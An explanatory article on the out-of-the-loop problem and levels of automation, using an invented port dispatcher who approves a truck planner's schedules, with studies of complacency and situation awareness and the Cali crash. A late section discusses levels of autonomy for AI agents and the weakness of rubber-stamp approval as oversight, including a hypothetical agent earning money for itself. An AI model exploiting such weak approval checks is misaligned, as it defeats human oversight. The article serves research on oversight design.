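# The out-of-the-loop performance problem and levels of automation: can a person who only approves a machine's plans catch a bad one or take over?

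## The problem and the approver's job

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is the reduced ability of people who supervise automation to notice its failures and take over from it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, were writing about it around 1980, mostly in relation to aircraft cockpits and process plants, where computers had taken over moment-to-moment control and people had become monitors. The problem can also arise when a machine makes plans and a person, here called the approver, only accepts or rejects them.

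In an invented example, one dispatcher at a container port supervises 12 driverless trucks that run between the quay cranes and the storage stacks. A planning program proposes a revised schedule every 2 minutes, or 240 in an eight-hour shift. The trucks follow a new schedule only after the dispatcher accepts it, an arrangement called management by consent. Three of the 240 schedules are bad because the planner's data is missing something, such as a lane closed for repairs that its map still shows as open.

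A dispatcher who accepted every schedule unread would be right 237 times out of 240, or 98.75% of the time, but would stop none of the three bad ones. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging an approver. The measure that matters is the catch rate, the share of bad plans that the approver rejects or corrects, which is zero for this dispatcher.

### What the approver keeps of supervisory control

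The dispatcher's job is a reduced form of supervisory control, in which a machine does the direct controlling and a person sets its goals, monitors it and sometimes overrides it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, trace the term to an analogy with managing people. A human supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back summaries of the results. The report divides the supervisor's work into a cycle of five functions. The second, instructing the computer, is also called teaching.

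| Function | What a full supervisor does | What the port dispatcher keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Decides what the computer should control and when to shut it down | Almost nothing, since the planner drafts every schedule |
| Teach | Programs the plan into the computer | A choice between "accept" and "reject" |
| Monitor | Watches normal operation and makes small adjustments | The watching, without the adjustments |
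| Intervene | Breaks into the automatic control to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand | Rejecting a schedule, and routing trucks by hand if the planner fails |
| Learn | Draws lessons from experience for the next plan | The experience, with no plan of her own to use it in |

In Sheridan and Hennessy's scheme, monitoring and adjusting form a fast inner loop, intervening leads back to instructing after a longer delay, and learning leads back to planning after the longest. An approval role cuts off the last step of the two slower loops, the return to instructing and to planning. A dispatcher may work out over some weeks that the schedules always allow too little time at crane 3, but unless somebody gives her a way to change the planner's settings, she can only use that knowledge to reject schedules more often.

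### One replanning cycle

In one replanning cycle, the machine checks the situation, revises its plan and, once allowed, carries out the revised plan. Suppose a repair crew closes lane 7 at 10:00 and nobody updates the map.

1. The planner reads in the position and load of each truck, the queue at each crane and the map of the yard.
2. It computes a new schedule. On these data the best one sends trucks 4 and 9 down lane 7.
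3. At 10:02 the new schedule appears on the dispatcher's screen.
4. The dispatcher compares it with what she knows about the yard, and accepts or rejects it.
5. If she accepts, the trucks start to follow it. If she rejects it, they keep to the last schedule she accepted. Either way, their new positions become input for the 10:04 cycle.

The error enters at step 1 and doesn't show in steps 2 and 3. The schedule is internally consistent, and it may even look better than the previous one because lane 7 is the shorter route. Step 4 is the only point where anyone can stop the error, and the dispatcher can do so only if she has learned of the closure from a source other than the planner, such as a radio call, a camera or the view from the window.

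Accepting the schedule may also hide the evidence that it was bad. The two trucks stop at the barrier, the next cycle registers them as late, and the planner reassigns their remaining jobs to other trucks, so the screen looks orderly again. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the same effect in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure because it keeps compensating for the disturbance until the trend is beyond control.

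### Noticing a failure and taking over

The out-of-the-loop problem covers two abilities, and a person can have either one without the other.

A dispatcher who sees the barrier on a camera and rejects the 10:02 schedule has noticed the failure. If technicians then have to switch the planner off to repair its map, she must route 12 trucks by hand, so she needs to know where each truck is, what it carries and which crane is waiting for it. Bainbridge gives two reasons why she may not manage. First, skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Second, a working picture of the process takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing, and 15 minutes in the port covers seven schedules.

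Accident investigators have also noted this delay. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) draws on research showing that an aircraft may stray further off its steady course even after the pilot has detected a fault, because the pilot needs time to work out the aircraft's state before correcting the problem.

A veteran who routed trucks by hand for twenty years and still practises every week could take over at once. But only 1 schedule in 80 is bad, and nothing on the screen prompts her to look harder at that one. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, going back to Norman Mackworth's in 1950, for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens. It is uncertain how far this applies to reading schedules. Earl Wiener and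 Renwick Curry, who studied cockpit automation for NASA, had already pointed out in *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980) that vigilance research dealt mainly with simple perception, such as detecting a light. Most real monitoring takes more thought. Their example is a pilot who works out from speed, distance and fuel flow whether the remaining fuel will last to the destination. The dispatcher's task looks more like the pilot's calculation than like watching for a light, and Wiener and Curry listed it as an open question whether performance on such tasks also declines with time on watch.

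A designer's remedy for one half of the problem may do nothing for the other. For example, weekly practice at routing by hand does not inform the dispatcher about lane 7, and an alarm for closed lanes does not maintain her routing skill.

### Situation awareness

Both abilities depend on what the approver knows at the moment she needs it. The usual name for this knowledge is situation awareness, and the usual definition comes from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who formulated it in 1988. As set out by Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, it has three levels:

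- **Level 1, perception** of the relevant elements in the surroundings. The dispatcher knows that there is a barrier across lane 7.
- **Level 2, comprehension** of what they mean. She realises that the schedule on her screen sends trucks 4 and 9 into that barrier.
- **Level 3, projection** of their state into the near future. She foresees that both trucks will be stuck within a few minutes and that the crane they serve will stand idle.

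A person can have one level without the next. A dispatcher who heard about the lane 7 closure over the radio at 10:00 has level 1 and could truthfully say she knew about it, but she may still accept the 10:02 schedule because she does not connect the message with two thin lines on a map.

Endsley traces the out-of-the-loop problem to a loss of skills and a loss of situation awareness. She attributes the loss of awareness to poor monitoring, changes in the feedback people get, and processing information passively rather than actively. An approver is exposed to all three, because a person can read a schedule without finding out which lanes are open, which they would have to do to draw one up.

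### From "can we automate it?" to "should we?"

When Wiener and Curry wrote, microprocessors had made it feasible to automate much of the cockpit. They argued that the question had become whether a function should be automated, rather than whether it could be. They worked from accident and incident reports and from interviews with crews and airline managers, and much of what they produced was a list of unanswered questions. Is a person who monitors better or worse at detecting failures than one who is actively controlling? Is there a "warmup" delay when a passive monitor has to become a controller? Should an automatic system make a change and then inform the operator, or wait until the operator has acknowledged it? The port answered this last question for its own system when it gave its dispatcher an accept button.

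Wiener and Curry's evidence of skill loss was suggestive at best. They knew of no accident in which investigators had cited it, but instructors had noticed it in pilots who used automatic equipment a great deal. One training manager reported doubling the en-route training of good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated airliner before moving to an older type. Wiener and Curry also suspected that equipment of middling reliability was the most dangerous. Crews expect very unreliable equipment to fail and get good at handling it, and they seldom have to step in when equipment is very reliable. Equipment in between seems highly reliable, so they are not ready when it fails. A planner that is right 79 times out of 80 may well fall in that middle range.

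Bainbridge argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the automation and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because something is already wrong, yet the operator now gets less practice. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem with monitoring, and concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". The computer is there because it decides faster than a person can, weighs more factors and applies more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is unclear on what basis it can overrule them.

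Whether that conclusion holds for an approver depends on why the plans are bad. No dispatcher could tell within 2 minutes whether another schedule for 12 trucks would finish the ship sooner, so the conclusion seems right for that kind of error. But the port's three bad schedules are bad because the planner was missing facts. To catch them, the dispatcher needs a source of information about the yard that is independent of the planner and enough time to check the schedule against it, but she doesn't need to calculate better than the planner. She can't catch them if her only view of the yard is the planner's own map.

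Bainbridge concluded from this that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. But she also reports a study by A. R. Ephrath in which a system did worse with computer aid than without, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three domains and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

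### The accident near Cali

On the night of 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain while descending towards Cali, Colombia. Of the 163 people on board, 159 died. Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, found that nothing on the aircraft had malfunctioned (*AA965 Cali Accident Report*, 1996).

The pilots were navigating through the flight management system, a computer that displays a course and steers the aircraft along it once a pilot executes the entry. They were late, and after a four-second exchange they accepted the controller's offer of a more direct approach to a different runway. The new approach led past a radio beacon called Rozo, which was marked "R" on their paper chart, so one of the pilots entered "R". The computer listed 12 beacons with that identifier, nearest first, but Rozo was not among them because the database listed it only under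 its full name. The first on the list was Romeo, near Bogotá, 132 miles away. The airline required crews to verify the coordinates of any such change and get the other pilot's approval before executing it. The crew executed the change without doing either, and the aircraft turned left towards the mountains while still descending.

The aircraft flew east for about a minute. The first officer asked where they were, and the captain kept searching the computer for another beacon, Tulua, which had disappeared from the display after an earlier entry and was by then behind them. Once both pilots understood they were off course, they turned right, back towards the runway's centreline, but there was now high ground in between. When the ground-proximity alarm sounded, the crew applied full power and raised the nose, with the speedbrakes still extended. The recording ends 13 seconds after the alarm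 began.

The crew noticed their sideways error late. In Endsley's reading of the accident, they corrected it but kept descending, and showed no sign of knowing how close the terrain was. Their display showed a clear path to a single goal but no mountains.

At Cali, unlike at the port, the wrong course began with a pilot's own hurried entry, and Aeronautica Civil listed the crew's planning and their use of the automation first among the probable causes. The crash is therefore better evidence about the checking step than about faulty planners. A rule required a second person to approve each change, but it had no effect under time pressure. Training did not prevent the failure either. The airline had used a very similar crash in Nepal to teach nearly all its pilots, probably including these two, about the risks of highly automated aircraft. Aeronautica Civil doubted that more such guidance would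 help, because pilots who have lost situation awareness are in no position to recognise this.

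## Describing who does what: levels and stages of automation

The airline's approval rule at Cali covered only one step of the work and left open who should gather the facts behind a course change, look for alternatives or carry it out. The port's accept button also covers only one step, and what the dispatcher can catch depends on who does the others. Human-factors researchers describe this division of work in two main ways. The level of automation is how much of a given function the machine does and how much say the person keeps. The stage is the kind of work the machine does: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out.

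### The ten levels of 1978

The best-known scale of levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The scale runs from a person doing nearly everything to a machine working entirely alone, which Sheridan and Verplank thought nobody yet knew how to achieve under the sea. Most people now know the scale from a shorter list in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000).

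| Level | Original scale (1978) | Short list (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer, which carries it out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
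| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
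| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know | The computer informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report it | The computer decides everything and ignores the person |

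The port is at level 5, since its trucks follow a schedule only if the dispatcher approves it. At level 6, the trucks would follow the schedule unless she vetoed it. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models how a person and a machine share the decision to engage a target. In that model, the only difference between approval and veto is whether the person has to act for the machine's choice to go ahead.

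Small differences between the lists matter to an approver. At level 6, the original list gives the person plenty of time to stop the action. The short list limits that time, so a designer could cite level 6 for a veto window of five seconds. The lowest levels also differ. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) points out that the computer in the 1978 scale carries out the decision even at those levels. That fits the port better than the short list does, because the trucks still drive themselves when technicians switch the planner off and the dispatcher routes them by hand.

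*Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) reprints a third wording, which changes level 5. The computer offers a restricted set of alternatives, suggests one, and carries it out if the person approves. The dispatcher might then see three schedules with one marked as best, while under the other two wordings she may see a single schedule with nothing to compare it to. A specification that requires "approval at level 5" doesn't determine which of these screens she gets.

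The short list also dropped most of the original's structure. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, the 1978 table ran to three pages and listed the person's and the computer's parts separately, with arrows between them. It used six functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the person about it. In these terms, the port's planner gets the options, selects one and starts it, and the dispatcher approves it. Only the human can request options on the original scale, so Sheridan and Verplank had in mind a person who begins each round of work by requesting them. The port's planner runs on a schedule, so nobody requests options in any of the dispatcher's 240 rounds.

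The table's original title also limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and a port schedule involves more than one. If each schedule gives each of the 12 trucks a route, the dispatcher's 240 decisions a shift cover 2,880 routes. In the 10:02 schedule, ten routes were sound and two led to the barrier, but she could only accept or reject all twelve together. Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan as being surprised at how seriously people took the level descriptions.

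### Four functions in four columns

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) set out a scale with a separate column for each of four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to check the system's state. Generating means devising options for reaching the goal, selecting means choosing one, and implementing means carrying it out.

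| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
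| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In the port, the planner generates and implements the schedules, and both it and the dispatcher monitor as long as she has a radio and cameras. Selecting is harder to place because the table has no column for approving. If refusing a new schedule counts as choosing the old one, the dispatcher selects, and the port is a Rigid System at level 7. If the planner has already made the selection before she sees the schedule, the port is at level 9, which is called "supervisory control" in a narrower sense than usual. Level 6 would fit only if she could also draw up schedules. The same arrangement is at level 5 on the 1978 scale, which also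 has ten levels.

Kaber and Endsley list the "passive information processor" among the roles that put a person out of the loop. A person in this role, like someone who approves a machine's plans, has to understand what another controller is doing in order to accept or reject it.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested the ten levels on thirty university students, who had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. They found no significant difference in how many tasks the students dealt with when a person selected the option, as at level 7, and when the computer did, as at level 9. But performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options together than when either did so alone.

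The failures in this experiment were sudden returns to manual control, so the students never had to catch a bad plan. With thirty people, a non-significant difference could also still be real. But the result is a reason to record each function separately, because a two-level difference between systems can affect the work less than a one-level difference, depending on which functions differ.

### Four stages, and what "level 5" hides

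Parasuraman and colleagues split the work more broadly, following the steps by which a person handles information. A machine can take over any of four stages to any extent, and one system can be at a different level in each. Applied to the port, the stages look like this:

| Stage | What the planner does | What the dispatcher does |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Reads truck positions, loads, crane queues and the map | Picks up what she can by radio, by camera or from the window |
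| Information analysis | Forecasts delays and works out the fastest routes | Nothing that the system asks of her |
| Decision and action selection | Drafts schedules and puts one forward | Accepts or rejects it |
| Action implementation | Sends the routes to the trucks, which drive them | Nothing, unless the planner fails |

The planner's rating of "level 5 of 10" applies only to the third row, so if the port's managers used it to describe the whole system, they would make it sound as though person and machine share the work about equally. The planner does all the analysis and, within the third row, generates every option. The lane 7 error enters in the first row, where the dispatcher's approval has no effect.

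Suppose instead that the dispatcher kept the lane map herself and the planner could not run until she had confirmed it. The planner would still act only with her approval, so the port would still be at level 5. But the planner would now get information about the closure from her, and she would know which lanes were open because she had just entered them.

Johnson and colleagues make the same point with a machine at level 6, which is classed as semi-autonomous. It gets the options, selects one, starts the action and reports on it, while the person makes requests and approves. The machine is fully autonomous in the sense that it does all the task work without help, but it has no autonomy in the sense of freedom from outside control, because it acts only when a person asks and agrees. The label "semi-autonomous" averages these two senses and describes neither accurately. They add that almost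 any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. For example, the port's planner is fully autonomous if its task is defined as scheduling trucks on a correct map.

They also doubt that getting options is a less important function than selecting one. Whoever gets the options can leave some out, and a person with no other source cannot know which. On the morning of the lane 7 closure, the planner may well have considered a schedule that avoided the lane and took slightly longer. The dispatcher could reject the schedule on her screen, but she had no way to learn about the other one.

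### Degree of automation

A profile of four stages is more informative than a single number but harder to compare. Researchers who want to compare experiments therefore use degree of automation, which combines levels and stages into an overall ranking of "more" or "less" automation. The ranking follows three rules, each of which assumes all else is equal.

1. **A higher level is more automation.** If the trucks followed each new schedule unless the dispatcher vetoed it, the port would rank higher than it does now.
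2. **A later stage is more automation.** A program that helps to choose schedules ranks above one that gives the same amount of help with forecasting queues.
3. **Higher levels at more stages are more automation.** A program that makes the forecasts and drafts the schedules by itself ranks above one that only helps with the forecasts.

The rules give no clear ranking when one system has a higher level of automation at an earlier stage and the other has a lower level at a later stage. The port's dispatcher, for example, might use one of two programs. Program A gathers all the yard data and forecasts the queues without help, then leaves her to write the schedule. Program B leaves the gathering and forecasting to her, but suggests three schedules from which she picks one. Program A ranks higher under the first rule, and Program B ranks higher under the second.

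Scoring the stages does not settle which program is more automated. With 0 for manual work, 1 for partial automation and 2 for full automation, A scores 2, 2, 0, 0 and B scores 0, 0, 1, 0. Adding up the scores puts A ahead by 4 to 1, but going by the latest stage that each program reaches puts B ahead. Adding is valid only if a step up in gathering information counts exactly as much as a step up in choosing an action, and nobody has established a common unit for the two. Degree of automation can therefore rank some pairs of programs but not others, and it cannot show how far apart they are.

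The numbering of Kaber and Endsley's scale hides a similar conflict. The computer generates all the options at level 7 but only some of them at level 8, where it takes over selecting which one to use. Ranking level 8 higher is a judgement that selecting counts for more than generating.

Real redesigns can fall into such a gap. The port's managers might hand the lane map to the dispatcher and, to save her time, replace approval with a veto. Researchers have pooled experiments to test whether a higher degree of automation improves routine work but worsens performance when the machine fails, and they disagree. Resolving that disagreement would not settle the managers' choice, because nobody can say whether the old or the new arrangement has the higher degree of automation.

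### Do levels mislead designers?

The US Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, criticized levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). A task force of the board reviewed many studies of "levels of autonomy", the usual military name for such scales, and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. In a briefing, the board told the Department of Defense to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy".

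The task force had watched the armed services spend time and money on competing definitions and treat the levels as milestones, as if each were a harder version of the one before. It argued that such programmes concentrate on the computer and neglect the displays and tools that show operators whether the machine is still working to the right priorities. Extra staff then have to fill the gaps. It also objected that no vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission, because many functions run at once and each can pass between person and computer. At the port, the dispatcher likewise approves schedules for most of a shift, but she routes all 12 trucks herself while technicians repair the planner, so "level 5" is wrong for that part of the day.

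The task force proposed dropping levels and instead looking at who makes which decisions up the chain of command, how the division of work changes over a mission, and what gets worse elsewhere with each gain in automation. For example, a planner built to follow its plan efficiently may fail to detect that the plan no longer fits the situation.

The task force based its argument on what its members had seen in the services, not on a comparison of programmes with and without levels. Much of its complaint is about misuse: it described Sheridan's levels as a vocabulary for the state of the interaction at a given moment, which later readers mistook for a series of steps to progress through. Most of this criticism does not apply to a designer who uses the levels to describe one function at a time.

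Johnson and colleagues object to an assumption behind the scale, that a designer can move a task from the person to the machine without changing anything else. They hold that people and machines working together depend on each other throughout, and that a designer should write down what each needs from the other at every step. In their worked example, a person approving an action needs to receive the action itself, the reasoning behind it and some indication of the computer's confidence. The port's dispatcher receives only the action. In the worked example, the computer also relies on the person for the state of the surroundings, among other things, when it gets its options.

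In the port, that entry would have exposed the problem with lane 7. A designer filling in the list would have to ask how the planner learns that a lane is closed, and would find that somebody has to remember to update the map. Labeling the planner "level 5" doesn't raise that question. The four stages are more helpful, since they at least show that the planner gathers its own information. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do and can create new demands for coordination, so they did not treat person and machine as interchangeable. Johnson and colleagues reply that sorting the work into four kinds still leaves out how the kinds depend on one another.

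Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other. He puts them on separate axes and recommends a high level of both. Suppose the dispatcher could mark lane 7 as closed and get a new schedule within seconds. She would have more control and the planner would do just as much, but the port would stay at level 5.

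The researchers' dispute over levels of automation culminated in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the issue opened with a critique of the whole approach by David Kaber, one of the two people behind the four-column scale. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others would address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley also defended levels as a key aspect of the design of autonomous systems.

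Kaber and Endsley's 1997 article had already proposed levels of automation as a remedy for the out-of-the-loop problem. Like Bainbridge, they objected to giving the person only the tasks left over after automation. They argued that assigning functions one at a time forces engineers to consider what the person can do as well as what the computer can, both in normal operation and when something fails.

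For an approval role, the critics seem right about the single number, which hides the facts that matter most to the dispatcher. Their case against the columns and stages is weaker, because these show at a glance that she has no part in drafting the schedules. But a table of who does what needs Johnson and colleagues' list beside it, because the port's three bad schedules come from something the planner needed and did not get.

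### Levels for AI agents

Researchers have since returned to levels to describe AI agents, programs that use AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat the level as the designer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

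A request for research on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States illustrates all five levels. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, a collaborator edits the agent's plan directly. At level 3, a consultant asks for changes and the agent rewrites the plan. At level 4, an approver can see the plan, but the agent does not ask for an opinion on it. It contacts the approver only when it cannot continue, needs a password or needs agreement to a consequential action. At level 5, an observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

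The port's dispatcher fits none of these roles. She accepts or rejects every plan, which makes her more involved than Feng and colleagues' approver, but she can't ask for changes as their consultant can. Their scheme puts plan review at levels 2 and 3, so a designer who takes "approver" to mean someone who reviews plans will misread it.

Feng and colleagues consider level 4 best for work with many low-stakes decisions, and they list "meaningless rubber stamping" among its unsolved problems. They also doubt that a simple approval makes an agent much safer. They consider a level 4 agent that can earn money for itself once its user approves about as risky as a level 5 agent that can do so without approval.

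The same role name can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes one published by Morris and colleagues in 2023. At level 2 of that scale, the AI is the consultant and takes part only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, the user is the consultant. Organisations may still attach rules to the numbers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It describes level 4 as needing approval only in specified risk scenarios. If an organisation put the port's planner at level 4 because the dispatcher "approves" its schedules, it would record that she sees only a few risky ones, when she sees all 240.

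Feng and colleagues also propose a test for assigning the level. Testers first run the agent alone, then add more and more help from a user, beginning with approvals and rejections, until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. If the port's managers required a 95% success rate, their planner would pass alone, since 98.75% of its schedules are sound, and would count as level 5. A less accurate planner in the same port would get a lower level, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. The test also doesn't measure how well the dispatcher catches errors, so the planner would get the same level whether she stopped all three bad schedules or none.

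## Why approving can weaken understanding

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) traces out-of-the-loop problems to low situation awareness in the people who monitor automation. Their awareness can be low for different reasons. Suppose the dispatcher accepts the 10:02 schedule, which sends trucks 4 and 9 into the barrier in lane 7. She may not have checked the cameras because the planner is nearly always right. She may have seen the barrier on a camera without realizing that the trucks would hit it. Or she may have had no way of knowing about the barrier, because the trucks no longer have drivers who would report it by radio.

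These explanations match the causes that Endsley lists: poor monitoring, passive processing and changed feedback. The port's records would look the same in each case, since they show only an acceptance at 10:02. But a remedy for one cause may not fix the others, just as adding cameras won't help a dispatcher who has stopped looking at the ones she has.

### Checking a reliable machine less

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, explained it with an idea from Langer's work on mindfulness. People form a view of a device when they first meet it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage this. If the idea is right, a machine whose reliability never changes should cause more complacency than one whose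 reliability varies.

In a test of this, 24 adults used a simple flight simulator with three tasks on one screen. They kept a target centred with a joystick and two fuel tanks at the right level by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the program missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

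| Reliability of the program | Faults it corrected per block | Faults left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 | 7 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the program was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed. In the first block, the catch rate did not differ significantly between people whose program had constant reliability and people whose program had variable reliability. In each of the eleven later blocks, the variable group caught significantly more of the faults the program missed. Its catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off. The constant group then improved, but still caught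 fewer faults than the variable group.

A low catch rate doesn't by itself prove complacency, because a busy person may be right to look elsewhere. Two results count against that explanation here. People with a variable program caught more faults and did no worse with the joystick and the fuel. And people whose program missed seven faults a block caught no larger a share of them than people whose program missed two, although they had much more reason to look. But the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real difference between these last two.

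Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had other tasks to do, they caught fewer automation failures if the automation's reliability was constant than if it varied, and the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently either way. Constant reliability therefore seems to weaken monitoring when other work competes for attention.

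The port dispatcher gets only ten schedules in 20 minutes. If she also has to answer calls from ships and crane crews, these results suggest that she will start checking the cameras less often early in the shift, even though she knows the planner can be wrong. There is less reason to expect this if approving is her whole job. The comparison is loose because the simulator's program missed at least one fault in eight, while only one schedule in 80 is bad. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected in 1992 that complacency could still do harm at 99% reliability or more, but they had not tested this. The comparison is also loose because a drifting gauge was in plain view, while a schedule that uses a closed lane looks like any other.

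Kaber and Endsley describe a 1987 crash at Detroit in which the crew of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 began their take-off with the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed, in the wrong position. The crew relied on a warning system to alert them, but it had failed, and they did not check for themselves. Only one person on board survived. Treating the absence of a warning as evidence that all is well is a form of automation bias, and the dispatcher might do the same with a schedule that arrives without a warning. However, one accident can't show that this crew would have checked the flaps if the aircraft had had no warning system.

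### Reading a plan without making one

A dispatcher can look at every camera and still not understand what she sees. According to Kaber and Endsley, a person who accepts or rejects another controller's actions does much the same work as someone who monitors a system, such as scanning sources of information. A person in direct control also plans, decides, selects responses and carries them out.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether this difference matters in an experiment published in 1995 as *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People made decisions in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend a choice. Endsley and Kiris compared five arrangements:

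- the person decided without help;
- the system made recommendations and the person decided;
- the system decided, but acted only with the person's consent, as in the port;
- the system decided and acted unless the person vetoed it;
- the system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and people had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long people took to decide, and asked them questions to find out what they had perceived and what they had understood.

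People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure than people who had worked by hand, and low awareness went with slow decisions. People under automation knew the basic facts (level 1 of situation awareness) about as well as everyone else, but they had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for their goal (level 2). *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (Willems and Heiney, 2002), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, summarises the finding that people at lower levels of automation stayed involved in deciding, kept more of their awareness and were better able to do the task by hand.

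Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. The results support this, because people who had simply stopped looking should have missed the facts as well as their meaning. But this is an argument by elimination. The experiment did not isolate the cause, because it varied how much say people had, which changes more than how they process information. Someone whose judgement will not affect the outcome has less reason to work out what the facts mean, and may not try. To separate passive processing from low motivation, an experiment would have to give everyone the same say and vary only what they did with the information, for instance by having half the approvers write down their own choice before seeing the machine's.

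The finding still fits the dispatcher who hears on the radio that lane 7 is closed and accepts the 10:02 schedule anyway.

In Willems and Heiney's experiment, sixteen air traffic controllers each worked both as radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and as data controller, who assists. The same controllers were more aware of the traffic when they directed it. This fits the idea that active control maintains understanding, but the data controller also has other duties and spends time on other displays, so passivity is only one possible reason for the lower awareness.

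#### The generation effect

Memory research suggests one way passive reading could weaken understanding. People remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it, which is called the generation effect. In a typical experiment, people read some word pairs in full and complete others, such as "hot – c___", then take a memory test. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, put the average benefit at 0.40 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 people who produced the words would do better than the average person who only read them. Psychologists still disagree about what causes the effect. McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues used 310 experiments to assess competing theories in *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*.

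The effect implies that an approver will remember the current plan less well than someone who drafted it. Suppose the dispatcher accepts the schedule at 10:02, and at 10:03 the repair crew radios that lane 7 is closed. If she had drafted the schedule, she would be more likely to remember at once that trucks 4 and 9 were about to use that lane. Because she only read it, she may have to search the screen while the trucks keep moving.

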